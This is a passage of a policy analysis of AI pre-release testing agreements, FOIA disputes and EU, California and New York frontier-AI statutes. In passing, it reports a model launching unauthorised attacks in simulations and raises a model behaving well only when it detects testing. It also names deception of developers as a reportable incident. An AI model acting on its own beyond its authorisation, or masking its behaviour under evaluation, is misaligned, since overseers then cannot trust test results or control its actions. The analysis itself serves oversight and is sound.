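CAISI has also had trouble keeping leaders. Axios reported that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was pushed out as director after four days. Chris Fall then took over, shortly before the agreements of May 2026. In October, Reuters reported that CAISI officials were to move to the White House. The move could bring testing closer to decision-makers, or leave the institute with fewer people to do it.

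Britain's institute has been steadier. Rishi Sunak founded it, and it has continued through the 2024 change of governing party and under Burnham. But it has lost senior people, including its former chief scientist Geoffrey Irving. Developers can pay such experts far more than a ministry can, and an institute that loses them may keep its access but have less to offer developers in return.

A few officials in both countries had a great deal of influence. Lutnick could have closed the American institute in 2025 but renamed it instead. The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying with restoring British access, and another minister might not have tried as hard or succeeded. Cooperation that depends on a minister's personal contacts may have to start again after the next reshuffle.

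### The case for easy revision

A good argument for flexible agreements is that they can adapt to advances in AI more easily than laws can. NIST wrote that it had drafted the 2026 agreements to allow a rapid response to such advances. Biden's reporting duty, by contrast, applied to models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power, set in 2023. Developers have since found ways to get more ability out of the same amount, so the threshold would probably miss some models that now deserve attention. Legislators can change statutes, as the EU did when it postponed some of its AI Act's duties in 2026, but this usually takes months or years.

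The American renegotiation partly supports this argument. The government added classified testing and three more developers without waiting for Congress, at a time when models were becoming much better at hacking. But it also rewrote the agreements to fit a new secretary's directives and a new president's plan. Because the agreements were easy to revise, officials could respond to better models, and they could also change the purpose of the tests for political reasons. The texts are secret, so it is hard to tell which changes were made for which reason.

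The British dispute gives the argument much less support. Nothing about the technology changed between the launch of Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and the reported reversal 40 days later. Anthropic replaced the model after 69 days, so UK AISI was shut out for more than half of the model's time as the newest Mythos. Formal disputes can also end quickly, since the Commerce Department lifted its formal controls on Anthropic's models in June after only 18 days. This weakens a possible defence of informal arrangements, that informality let the two governments repair the damage quickly.

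Flexibility is most useful for the content of tests, such as which abilities to measure, how much computing power to allow and which safeguards to switch off, because these details should change whenever models do. There is much less reason to make access itself so easy to revise, since a testing institute needs to see new models however the technology develops. The present agreements leave access and the content of tests equally open to change.

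## What is published and who can demand an account

The American agreements are hard to judge because outsiders have never read them. To find out whether an agreement works, outsiders need the signed text, a record of which models the institute tested, and the test results. The British government publishes more of all three than the American government, but neither publishes enough to show whether developers are keeping their promises.

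| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the agreement | Full memoranda with three developers, but no detailed testing terms | Press releases only |
| Fact that a test took place | A running total and the names of some models | A running total and the names of some models |
| Result of the test | Reports on selected models, including the newest American ones | Reports on Chinese models, with recent findings on American models left mostly to their developers |

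The British texts reveal less than they seem to, because the terms that govern testing are probably in other documents, which DSIT has not published.

In May 2026, the US Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, then took the page down within a week. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the link first led to an error message and then to CAISI's own site. The announcement is still available in the email NIST sent to subscribers. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, was still asking the commerce secretary why CAISI had removed documents about its agreements.

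The secrecy probably dates from the start, since the Congressional Research Service told Congress in July that the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing.

Both institutes publish totals for their tests, which don't show whether a particular model was tested. That matters because a missing test is the clearest sign of a broken promise. The public learned from the Financial Times, not from UK AISI, that the institute had not received Mythos 5.1 before its release. A list of models with the date the institute got access to each would have shown this in September 2026 and settled the 2025 argument over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

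### What CAISI stopped publishing

The Associated Press was too broad when it reported in November 2026, in an article carried by ABC News, that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. NIST lists CAISI evaluations of four Chinese models from 2026: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, the last published on 14 August. CAISI has also issued advice on handling incidents during training and testing, and a draft guide to measuring how much AI improves people's ability to do a task, which is open for public comment until 22 February 2027.

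The public no longer gets CAISI's findings on American models, and most of that loss came earlier. The last full evaluation of an American model on NIST's list appears to be the joint test of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. When CAISI found flaws in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in 2025, NIST directed readers to the companies' own blog posts for the details.

The reported order to stop publishing came in June 2026. In *CAISI Letter* (2026), Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, cited a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June on the White House's tighter control of CAISI. He asked Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let the unit publish its research "to the extent possible".

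Khanna complained that CAISI's latest reports on Chinese models no longer covered censorship and propaganda, although the administration had directed CAISI in its AI Action Plan to study both and publish the results "as appropriate". A business choosing between a Chinese and an American model can read a government report on the Chinese model's security, but has to rely largely on the developer for information about the security of the American one.

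### Freedom-of-information law

In the United States, anyone can ask a federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and the agency has 20 working days to respond. It can withhold information under nine exemptions, of which four matter most here:

- Exemption 1 covers classified information.
- Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, such as trade secrets that a company supplies under a cooperative research agreement.
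- Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential business information. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2019, a company no longer has to show that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm.
- Exemption 5 covers privileged internal documents, such as drafts and legal advice.

No one is publicly known to have requested CAISI's agreements with developers. If someone did, CAISI would normally have to consult the companies, which could object and sue to stop the release. But an agency must release whatever it can reasonably separate from exempt material. A model's design is plainly a trade secret, but a clause giving testers three weeks with each model probably isn't, so a request might succeed in part.

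The closest test so far concerns the voluntary framework of August 2026, which the White House has kept secret. In its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), dated 7 August, the non-profit Protect Democracy asked for the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of the companies involved. It also requested the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a voluntary clearinghouse for AI-related security flaws that the administration launched in July. Protect Democracy argued that without these records the public couldn't tell whether officials were serving the public interest or "partisan or private pecuniary interests".

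The group sued on 1 September and asked for a preliminary injunction, according to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Two weeks later, the group had 132 pages. Marcus (2026) qualified the headline *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* with the subtitle "Very partly".

On 15 September the group narrowed its request to four kinds of record, including the framework itself and the documents identifying trusted partners. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records (60 pages) it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). It refused despite having reached an agreement with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

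When the government refused to release the framework, it had to supply an index of what it was withholding. The index lists a seven-page Word document dated 31 July, withheld under Exemptions 1, 3 and 5. Classification is a plausible reason to withhold any passage on the secret cyber threshold. Exemption 5 looks weaker, since courts generally don't let agencies withhold a finished policy as if it were still under discussion. If officials gave companies the text, the argument would be weaker still, because the exemption is for documents within and between agencies. The government apparently didn't claim that the framework contained trade secrets.

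A judge can read the documents in private and order the release of all or part of them. No ruling on the refusal was known by early December.

A successful FOIA request may also take too long to be useful. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the federal backlog of requests reached a record in the 2025 financial year, and that the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to answer a simple request. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5.1 after 69 days, so a model could be replaced before an agency releases records about it.

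British law is somewhat more favourable to requesters. UK AISI is part of a ministry, so the Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to it. For most of the relevant exemptions, including those on commercial interests and national security, officials must weigh the public interest in disclosure against the harm. Anyone refused can complain to the Information Commissioner, who can order the release.

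Two British exemptions need no such weighing. One covers information that someone else gave the government in legally enforceable confidence, and the other covers information from or about the security services. A developer's list of known weaknesses would probably fall under the first. It is less clear whether UK AISI's test results would, because the institute produced them itself. A bare list of the models it has tested should be easier to obtain than the test results or the list of weaknesses.

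### What legislatures must be told

Lawmakers automatically receive some agreements that the public would have to request. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 requires the US executive branch to send Congress its binding international agreements. Officials could long avoid this duty by signing non-binding instruments instead, so Congress extended the law. Since September 2023, the State Department has had to report important non-binding instruments every month and publish their texts online within about four months, unless they are classified.

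An instrument counts as important if officials can reasonably expect it to have a significant effect on American foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee asks for it in writing. The second test lets the opposition obtain a text that the department considers too minor to report. But the law exempts instruments made under military or intelligence authorities, so an agreement between the National Security Agency and a foreign partner on testing models could be exempt.

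Britain has no equivalent. Under a 2010 statute, ministers must put most treaties before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying them, and the House of Commons can block ratification. These rules don't apply to a memorandum. The technology secretary followed good practice when she told Parliament about the 2024 memorandum with the United States 15 days after signing it, but no law required her to.

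Britain's asylum agreement with Rwanda illustrates the difference. The government made it as a memorandum in April 2022, so Parliament had no formal chance to examine it first. After losing in the Supreme Court in November 2023, the government replaced the memorandum with a treaty. The House of Lords then voted that ministers should not ratify the treaty until they had put promised safeguards in place. Ministers had the power to override that vote and did so, but they first had to defend the text in public.

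The American rule is much stronger on paper, but it covers only instruments with foreign partners. No general law requires CAISI to send Congress the text of its agreements with OpenAI or Anthropic. British ministers have no such duty either, but they have published their memoranda with developers in full. Disclosure of agreements with companies therefore depends mostly on each government's choice.

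### What secrecy can justify

Some findings are too dangerous to publish, such as a method for getting past a model's biological safeguards, which would help anyone who wanted a biological weapon. Publishing test questions would also let developers train on them. But an institute can describe a risk without explaining how to exploit it. For example, it can report that it found a universal jailbreak, how long that took and whether the developer fixed it, as UK AISI already does in some cases.

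Confidentiality also encourages developers to be candid. They have given institutes prototypes, internal policies and lists of known weaknesses, and might stop if they expected the press to report on them. In aviation, NASA has addressed a similar problem since 1976 by collecting confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots and air traffic controllers. It removes identifying details before publishing the reports, so others can learn from an error without knowing who made it. This would be harder in AI, because a handful of companies make the leading models and readers could often guess which company a report described.

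UK AISI hasn't obviously lost access by publishing criticism. It reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had launched unauthorised attacks in simulations, and by 1 December it had tested GPT-6.2 Astra with OpenAI's help. This is evidence against the fear that any unwelcome report ends the relationship, though one developer's behaviour over two months doesn't prove that publishing criticism is safe.

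Developers have good commercial reasons to keep an unreleased model's existence, launch date and design secret, but most of those reasons disappear once the model launches. After that, a developer that wants to conceal whether an institute tested its model is mainly protecting its reputation.

These arguments do little to justify hiding the text of an agreement. An attacker learns nothing useful from how many days testers get, who owns the results or what happens if a test harms a third party. The parties could keep any sensitive thresholds in a classified annex. Once a model is public, they can also disclose that it was tested. The arguments do justify removing details from published results and sometimes waiting for a fix before publishing, but not withholding all results for every American model.

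Withholding research can also harm security. In *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), the senator argued that open findings help other researchers and the companies that build AI tests. Budd also supported the NSA's classified work and wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together, so he evidently didn't think the government had to choose between secrecy and publication.

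### Actors and forums

Publication alone doesn't make anyone accountable. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A newspaper can question and criticise a company, but the company can decline to answer. A court can demand an answer and impose a penalty.

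Medical device regulation is an example of a complete accountability relationship. The US Food and Drug Administration reviews a manufacturer's evidence, publishes summaries of its decisions and collects reports of harm. Its advisory committees discuss products in public, and the agency can order a recall.

A developer under a testing agreement explains itself mainly through its system cards. UK AISI can ask it difficult questions but can't penalise it for a bad answer. OpenAI gave its reasons for releasing GPT-6 Astra before UK AISI had finished testing, but no one with power over the launch had a right to question it about them. Courts and the FTC can impose consequences, though usually only after someone has been harmed or misled. The agreements lack a forum that can examine a release decision when it is made and act if the reasons are poor. Some legislatures have begun to pass laws that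 fill part of this gap.

Institutes also make decisions that need explaining, such as which models to test and what to publish, and their own tests can go wrong. UK AISI's director answers to a ministry, and a parliamentary committee can call the director to give evidence. But MPs can't easily judge whether a cyber test was too easy or a safeguard report too favourable. After the July 2026 incident, UK AISI chose METR to review its work. METR has the right skills, but it also depends on developers for access. UK AISI didn't have to submit to a review or accept the findings. Britain has no independent technical body with a right to see the institute's confidential results.

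CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting director. Raman therefore runs CAISI and heads the organisation that supervises it. The Commerce Department's inspector general and Congress's auditors could still investigate, but neither routinely questions a director's judgement as a supervisor can.

A ministry should be able to explain whether the agreements as a whole are working, including when a developer refuses access. In Britain, ministers answer to Parliament, which can embarrass them and occasionally end their careers. But ministers have no duty to report a refusal, so Parliament lacks the information it needs to hold them to account well. In 2024, MPs asked for a list of tested models and the names of uncooperative companies. Two years later, when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, the government replied publicly that it and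 the company continued to collaborate closely.

In the United States the forum is Congress, but the Commerce Department has largely ignored some of its members. House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026) quotes a letter in which Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests "in nearly two years". She gave it until 6 November to reply. Congress can compel answers by subpoena, but this normally needs the majority's support, and Lofgren is in the minority.

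The FOIA lawsuit has come closer to Bovens's definition of accountability than anything in Congress. The government had to answer by a deadline, list its documents and give a legal reason for withholding each one, and a judge can overrule those decisions. But the judge will decide only whether the public may see the framework, not assess its quality.

### Scoring the arrangements

Tony Rost's *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* applies a broader standard. It rates six arrangements, including UK AISI and developers' voluntary commitments, on a scale from strong to failing.

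| Dimension | Main question | UK AISI | Voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Do those affected get reasons they could accept? | Strained | Failing |
| Accountability | Can an independent forum get information, question and penalise? | Adequate | Failing |
| Corrigibility | Can outsiders correct or stop the AI system? | Failing | Strained |
| Non-domination | Can affected people contest decisions? | Strained | Failing |
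| Subsidiarity | Does power sit at a suitable level of government? | Adequate | Strained |
| Resilience | Does the arrangement survive the failure of one part? | Strained | Failing |

The corrigibility scores are hard to accept. Rost rated UK AISI below companies acting alone because the institute can't compel a developer to change or withhold a model, while companies can correct their own models. But a company that works with UK AISI can still correct its models, and it also gains a team of skilled critics. Both arrangements should fail on the paper's own question, which is about external mechanisms.

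The accountability score for UK AISI has a different problem, because it covers both the institute and the developers. Rost cited the institute's published reports and parliamentary scrutiny, which make UK AISI fairly accountable for its own work but do much less to make developers accountable to it. "Adequate" is a reasonable score for the institute, but the score for developers should probably be "strained" or worse.

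Rost also wrote that none of Bovens's three conditions works for voluntary commitments. That is too harsh about the information condition, since developers have published unflattering results, and it overlooks that consumer-protection agencies can penalise misleading promises. Some of the evidence is also out of date. Rost rated international cooperation lower because the United States had withdrawn from joint testing, but CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026.

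The 36 scores are best read as one expert's answers to a checklist, because one person chose the dimensions and did all the scoring. Rost acknowledged this and asked for other raters to repeat the exercise. The paper also warns that, among its cases, the weakest arrangements govern the most capable AI systems, so the scores can't show whether weak institutions or powerful models cause the problems.

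The paper is more useful on the limits of disclosure. Rost separated ordinary secrecy, which a government can end by publishing a document, from problems that publication doesn't solve. If a model behaves well because it detects that it is being tested, publishing the full results will mislead readers more thoroughly. And if a company sets its own standard, tests itself and interprets the result, outsiders have no independent check even if they can read every page. The missing American texts are ordinary secrets, so they would be the easiest part of the problem to fix.

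### CAISI and the White House

On 8 November the Associated Press reported that CAISI officials had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics feared that politics would influence CAISI's decisions and that officials might soften its findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money.

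The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions about CAISI. In a statement, it instead described Trump's new task force and the report on AI risks he had commissioned from his science advisers, and promised continued American leadership.

The White House's involvement seems to have started well before November. An October report by The Information, relayed by Reuters, said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISI about six months earlier. That would be around April, two months before the reported halt to publication. Three senior CAISI officials were now to report to the two men. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Budd also sent his request for CAISI to publish again to Kratsios and Cairncross, not to Lutnick. This fits the view that the White House controlled what CAISI published, but doesn't prove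 it. No one has publicly identified a finding that the White House changed.

CAISI was never legally independent, since the secretary of its department can direct it, and a president may reasonably want advice from the government's own testers. The informality is the bigger concern. A formal transfer would create a record and make someone in the White House responsible for the unit. Under an informal arrangement, Lutnick remains answerable to Congress for decisions that Kratsios or Cairncross may have made, and the department and the White House can each refer questions to the other.

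CAISI's scientists have also lost a written protection they could have cited if a superior wanted to weaken a finding. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Wyden (2026), the Commerce Department removed explicit bans on political interference from its scientific integrity policy in August. Wyden, a Democrat, was mainly worried about the census, but he named NIST among the bodies at risk.

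### Dependence on the companies under test

Economists call it "regulatory capture" when an agency begins to serve the industry it oversees. Institutes are not regulators, but they have reasons to be gentle that most regulators lack. A food inspector can enter a factory even if the owner disliked the last report. UK AISI needs Anthropic's permission to see the next Mythos, and it has not always received such permission.

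Developers also supply much of what the testers need, including design documents and, under Anthropic's June promise to the US government, computing power. This makes tests better, but a company that decides where testers start looking, or how much computing power they can use, can influence what they find without asking for lenient treatment. Institutes recruit from the companies they test, because few other people have the skills, and many of those recruits may hope to go back.

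The ministries also add pressures. DSIT agreed in its memorandum to explore a "Gemini for Government" offer with the company whose models its institute tests. The memorandum's promise to avoid conflicts of interest covers only future purchasing.

UK AISI's published work shows little sign of capture, since the institute was frank about GPT-6 Astra and its own mistakes in July. But capture would be most visible in the reports an institute decided not to write, and outsiders can't count those without a list of tests. OpenAI's request for more money for CAISI, which the Associated Press mentioned, is also hard to interpret, because the company may value a competent tester or may prefer a friendly one to a regulator.

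One proposed safeguard is to establish CAISI in law and give it more money. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who sponsors a bill to do this, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. That is ten times its present budget. With that much money, CAISI could buy its own computing power and compete harder for staff. A statute would make CAISI harder to close, but would do little to prevent quiet interference unless it protected CAISI's director and its right to publish.

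Britain already has a model for that kind of protection. The Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the official economic and fiscal forecasts, is funded by the Treasury, but the law requires it to report and entitles it to the information it needs. Ministers can't appoint or dismiss its leaders without the consent of a parliamentary committee. A testing institute with similar protections could publish an awkward finding without first asking permission from a minister who was seeking investment from the developer.

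Even if an institute had money and a protected director, the company would still control access before release. The institute could reduce its dependence on the company by testing every major model again after launch, through ordinary paid accounts. These tests would reveal less than tests with the safeguards off, and the results would come too late to influence the launch. But a developer would find it hard to refuse the institute a product that it sells to everyone else, and the testers could ask about any large gap between the results from before and after launch.

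## How statutes in the EU, California and New York compare

Institutes depend on developers for early access because no British or American law entitles them to it. The EU's AI Act gives officials a right to test some models whether or not the developer agrees. The frontier AI laws in California and New York require developers to publish plans and report incidents, but let them choose who tests their models.

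### The EU's duties for the most powerful models

Most of the EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, concerns particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning their abilities could cause serious, large-scale harm. The European Commission presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold now under review. A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can add models below the threshold to the group.

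Developers have to tell the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that they will reach it, which can be months before launch. None of the published agreements commits a developer to warn an institute that early.

According to RGPD's *Article 55*, an online copy of the main provision, a developer must then test the model with up-to-date methods, including attacks on it. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its infrastructure from hackers. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026.

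### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can start by demanding documents. A developer can be fined for refusing alone, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. If the documents don't settle whether the developer is complying, the office can evaluate the model. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the act's panel of scientists. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the office must consult a board of national representatives before an evaluation, and any request for access must give reasons and a deadline.

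Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, the European Commission can ask for source code, model weights, the computers that run the model and every level of access the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would track the tests, which British officials had to negotiate for in 2023.

The Commission can hire outside experts for an evaluation, but it must consider whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. This precaution is sensible but could leave the Commission short of experts, since the evaluators with the most experience of frontier models got it by working with the companies that make them.

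If an evaluation raises serious concern, the European Commission can request safeguards under Article 93 of the EU AI Act. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, that would be more than €9 billion, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply.

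In an emergency, the July regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage and evidence that, on its face, the developer has broken the act. The Commission cannot order these measures just because a model is dangerous if the developer is handling the danger as the act requires.

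It is less clear how early the AI Office can test a model, and a court may have to decide. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer could therefore argue that the office has no power over its unreleased model. The Commission could reply that the act makes developers report models still in training and deal with risks from development, which would make little sense if the rules applied only after launch. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also says that some internal use counts as placing a model on the market, for example when a developer relies on the model to provide a service to others.

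### The Code of Practice

Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show they are meeting their duties. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but Meta refused to sign.

The Code is much more specific than the act. Under its safety and security chapter, a developer decides in advance what level of risk it will accept and agrees not to go ahead with a model that exceeds that level. The developer must also give the AI Office a detailed safety report by the time the model reaches the EU market. The Code also sets deadlines for first reports of serious incidents, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other kinds of harm.

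A company that refuses to sign the Code, as Meta did, still has the duties behind it. Under *Article 55*, it has to show the Commission other adequate means of compliance. Christoph noted that the Commission has promised signatories more trust and warned everyone else to expect more requests for information.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

In July 2026 the EU amended its AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amendment mainly delayed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring. These rules were due in August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products like medical devices. Legislators blamed late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments. They also gave companies with generative AI already on the market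 four more months, until 2 December 2026, to start marking its output as artificial.

The amendment did not change the duties on general-purpose models or the August 2026 enforcement date. It changed the Code's legal position slightly by removing the Commission's power to approve such codes through binding legislation. Legislators explained that a code has "limited legal effect" and that a developer who follows one is not presumed to have complied with the act.

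The AI Office also now supervises many AI systems whose developer made the underlying model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Christoph had warned in May that these extra tasks would strain an already understaffed office, and cited a report by the think tank Pour Demain recommending that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### Early enforcement in Europe

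The Commission has so far preferred dialogue to penalties. Its guidance calls "technical compliance dialogues" a "first tool of choice" and says this would not change in August 2026. The AI Office had been holding these dialogues for a year and expected to intensify them, keeping its formal powers for cases that the dialogues didn't resolve. In practice this is close to how UK AISI works, except that a developer knows the AI Office can use those powers if it stops answering.

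The Commission had already used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to investigate an AI tool. In January 2026 it opened a case against X over sexualised images that people had made with Grok, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). That law's history suggests that fines under the AI Act could be slow. The Commission opened its first case against X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later. A frontier model would have had several successors in that time.

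### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. He had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Any developer of such a model must publish a basic report on it and report critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have further duties. Only they face the act's civil penalties, so a start-up with a highly capable model but little revenue could break the rules without incurring one.

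These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including how they set danger thresholds, use outside evaluators and manage the risks of using their own models internally. If they change the framework significantly, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. No law required xAI to explain why it dropped its capability thresholds in August 2025.

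Before or when it deploys a model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. It can leave out trade secrets and security details if it describes what it omitted and why. "Deploying" a model includes giving it to any third party to use, so a release to selected partners counts, but lending the model to an institute for testing doesn't.

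California's statute also covers models that never reach the public. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

Under California's law, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly. They include catastrophic harm, stolen weights or loss of control if someone is hurt or killed, and a model deceiving its own developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The break-ins that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the summer of 2026 apparently injured nobody, so many of them probably fell outside the law. An analysis by the California Legislature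 shows that lawmakers had narrowed some categories to incidents that cause actual harm.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. The same penalty applies if a large developer breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. The act also protects employees who work on these risks when they take serious safety concerns to the attorney general or federal authorities, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel.

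Outsiders can't easily judge how well companies are complying. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services only has to publish anonymised totals, starting in 2027. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) called the act a "foundational but limited" regime and questioned whether disclosure adequately addresses catastrophic risk.

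### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE) in December 2025 on condition that legislators rewrite it to resemble California's law. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The bill that New York legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, omits this ban, which was the bill's most forceful part. It also uses California's tests of computing power and revenue. The original bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

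California and New York require nearly identical frameworks and model reports, though Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes them as identical. New York requires a company to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, while California requires only a description of how the company "approaches" it. The difference could matter if a developer publishes a vague description.

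New York's deadline for reporting an incident is much shorter, at 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe one has occurred. The act defines an incident the same way. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and again only large developers face them. The act has no section protecting whistleblowers.

The state is also setting up an office within its Department of Financial Services. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement with the office and paying a share of its costs. The statement mostly lists the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and the act gives the office no grounds for refusing it because a model is dangerous, so the requirement does not work as a safety licence. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less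 than 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million.

The office's power to make rules may matter more in the long run. It can consider extra reporting requirements that help safety and transparency, which might one day include warnings before a launch. California's emergency office has no comparable general power, and only the legislature can change the main definitions there.

### Federal attempts to displace state laws

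President Trump wants a single national policy on AI instead of different rules in each state, but Congress has been reluctant to preempt state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on them from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act days later, as The National Law Review noted.

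An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Congress can override one by statute, and a court can strike one down if it violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law. By June 2026 the administration was trying both routes, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Justice Department had joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, and members of both parties had released a draft bill that would temporarily override certain state AI laws. A victory over Colorado's law wouldn't necessarily threaten the laws in California and New York, which deal with safety disclosures rather than discrimination.

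Authorities in both states can let developers follow an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents, although New York would still require a copy of each report. California's SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and the federal government. New York's act has no similar exception. If CAISI's secret agreements are binding contracts with strict confidentiality clauses, they might therefore excuse a developer from publishing something that California requires, but non-binding memoranda would not.

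### The statutes beside the agreements

The American column below combines CAISI's agreements with the voluntary framework of August 2026.

| | EU AI Act | California | New York | US agreements | UK memoranda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10²⁵ operations, from any company offering them in the EU | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties for large developers | Same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | Developers that agree | Developers that agree |
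| Access to unreleased models | Power to demand access, with doubtful reach before release | None | None | By consent | By consent |
| Timing | Notice during training, safety report by launch under the Code | Report by launch, incidents within 15 days | Report by launch, incidents within 72 hours | Framework allows up to 30 days before trusted partners get a model | No fixed period |
| Publication | Summary of training data, plus safety summaries under the Code where needed | Safety framework and a report on each model | Same as California | Press releases, few results on American models | Memoranda, selected test results |
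| Sanction | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, restriction or recall | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | None published | None |
| Way out | Leave the EU market | Federal reporting standard or conflicting federal contract | Stay out of New York, or use a federal reporting standard | Decline or withdraw | Withdraw at any time |
| Time taken to create | Over three years to become law, two more to model enforcement | Under nine months | Nearly 13 months | Two months for the framework | About six months from promise to first tests |

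Statutes can pass quickly. California's legislators introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, according to AGORA's database entry *California SB 53*, and the governor signed it that September. It helped that they had debated the vetoed bill the year before. New York's bill dates from March 2025. The American voluntary framework was quicker than either, but it didn't have to pass a legislature or be published.

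### Two weeks before launch

Suppose that on 1 January 2027, when all these arrangements are in effect, a large American developer finds that its new model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous pathogen. No one has been hurt. The developer plans to launch the model on 15 January. It has signed the EU's Code and has agreements with CAISI and UK AISI.

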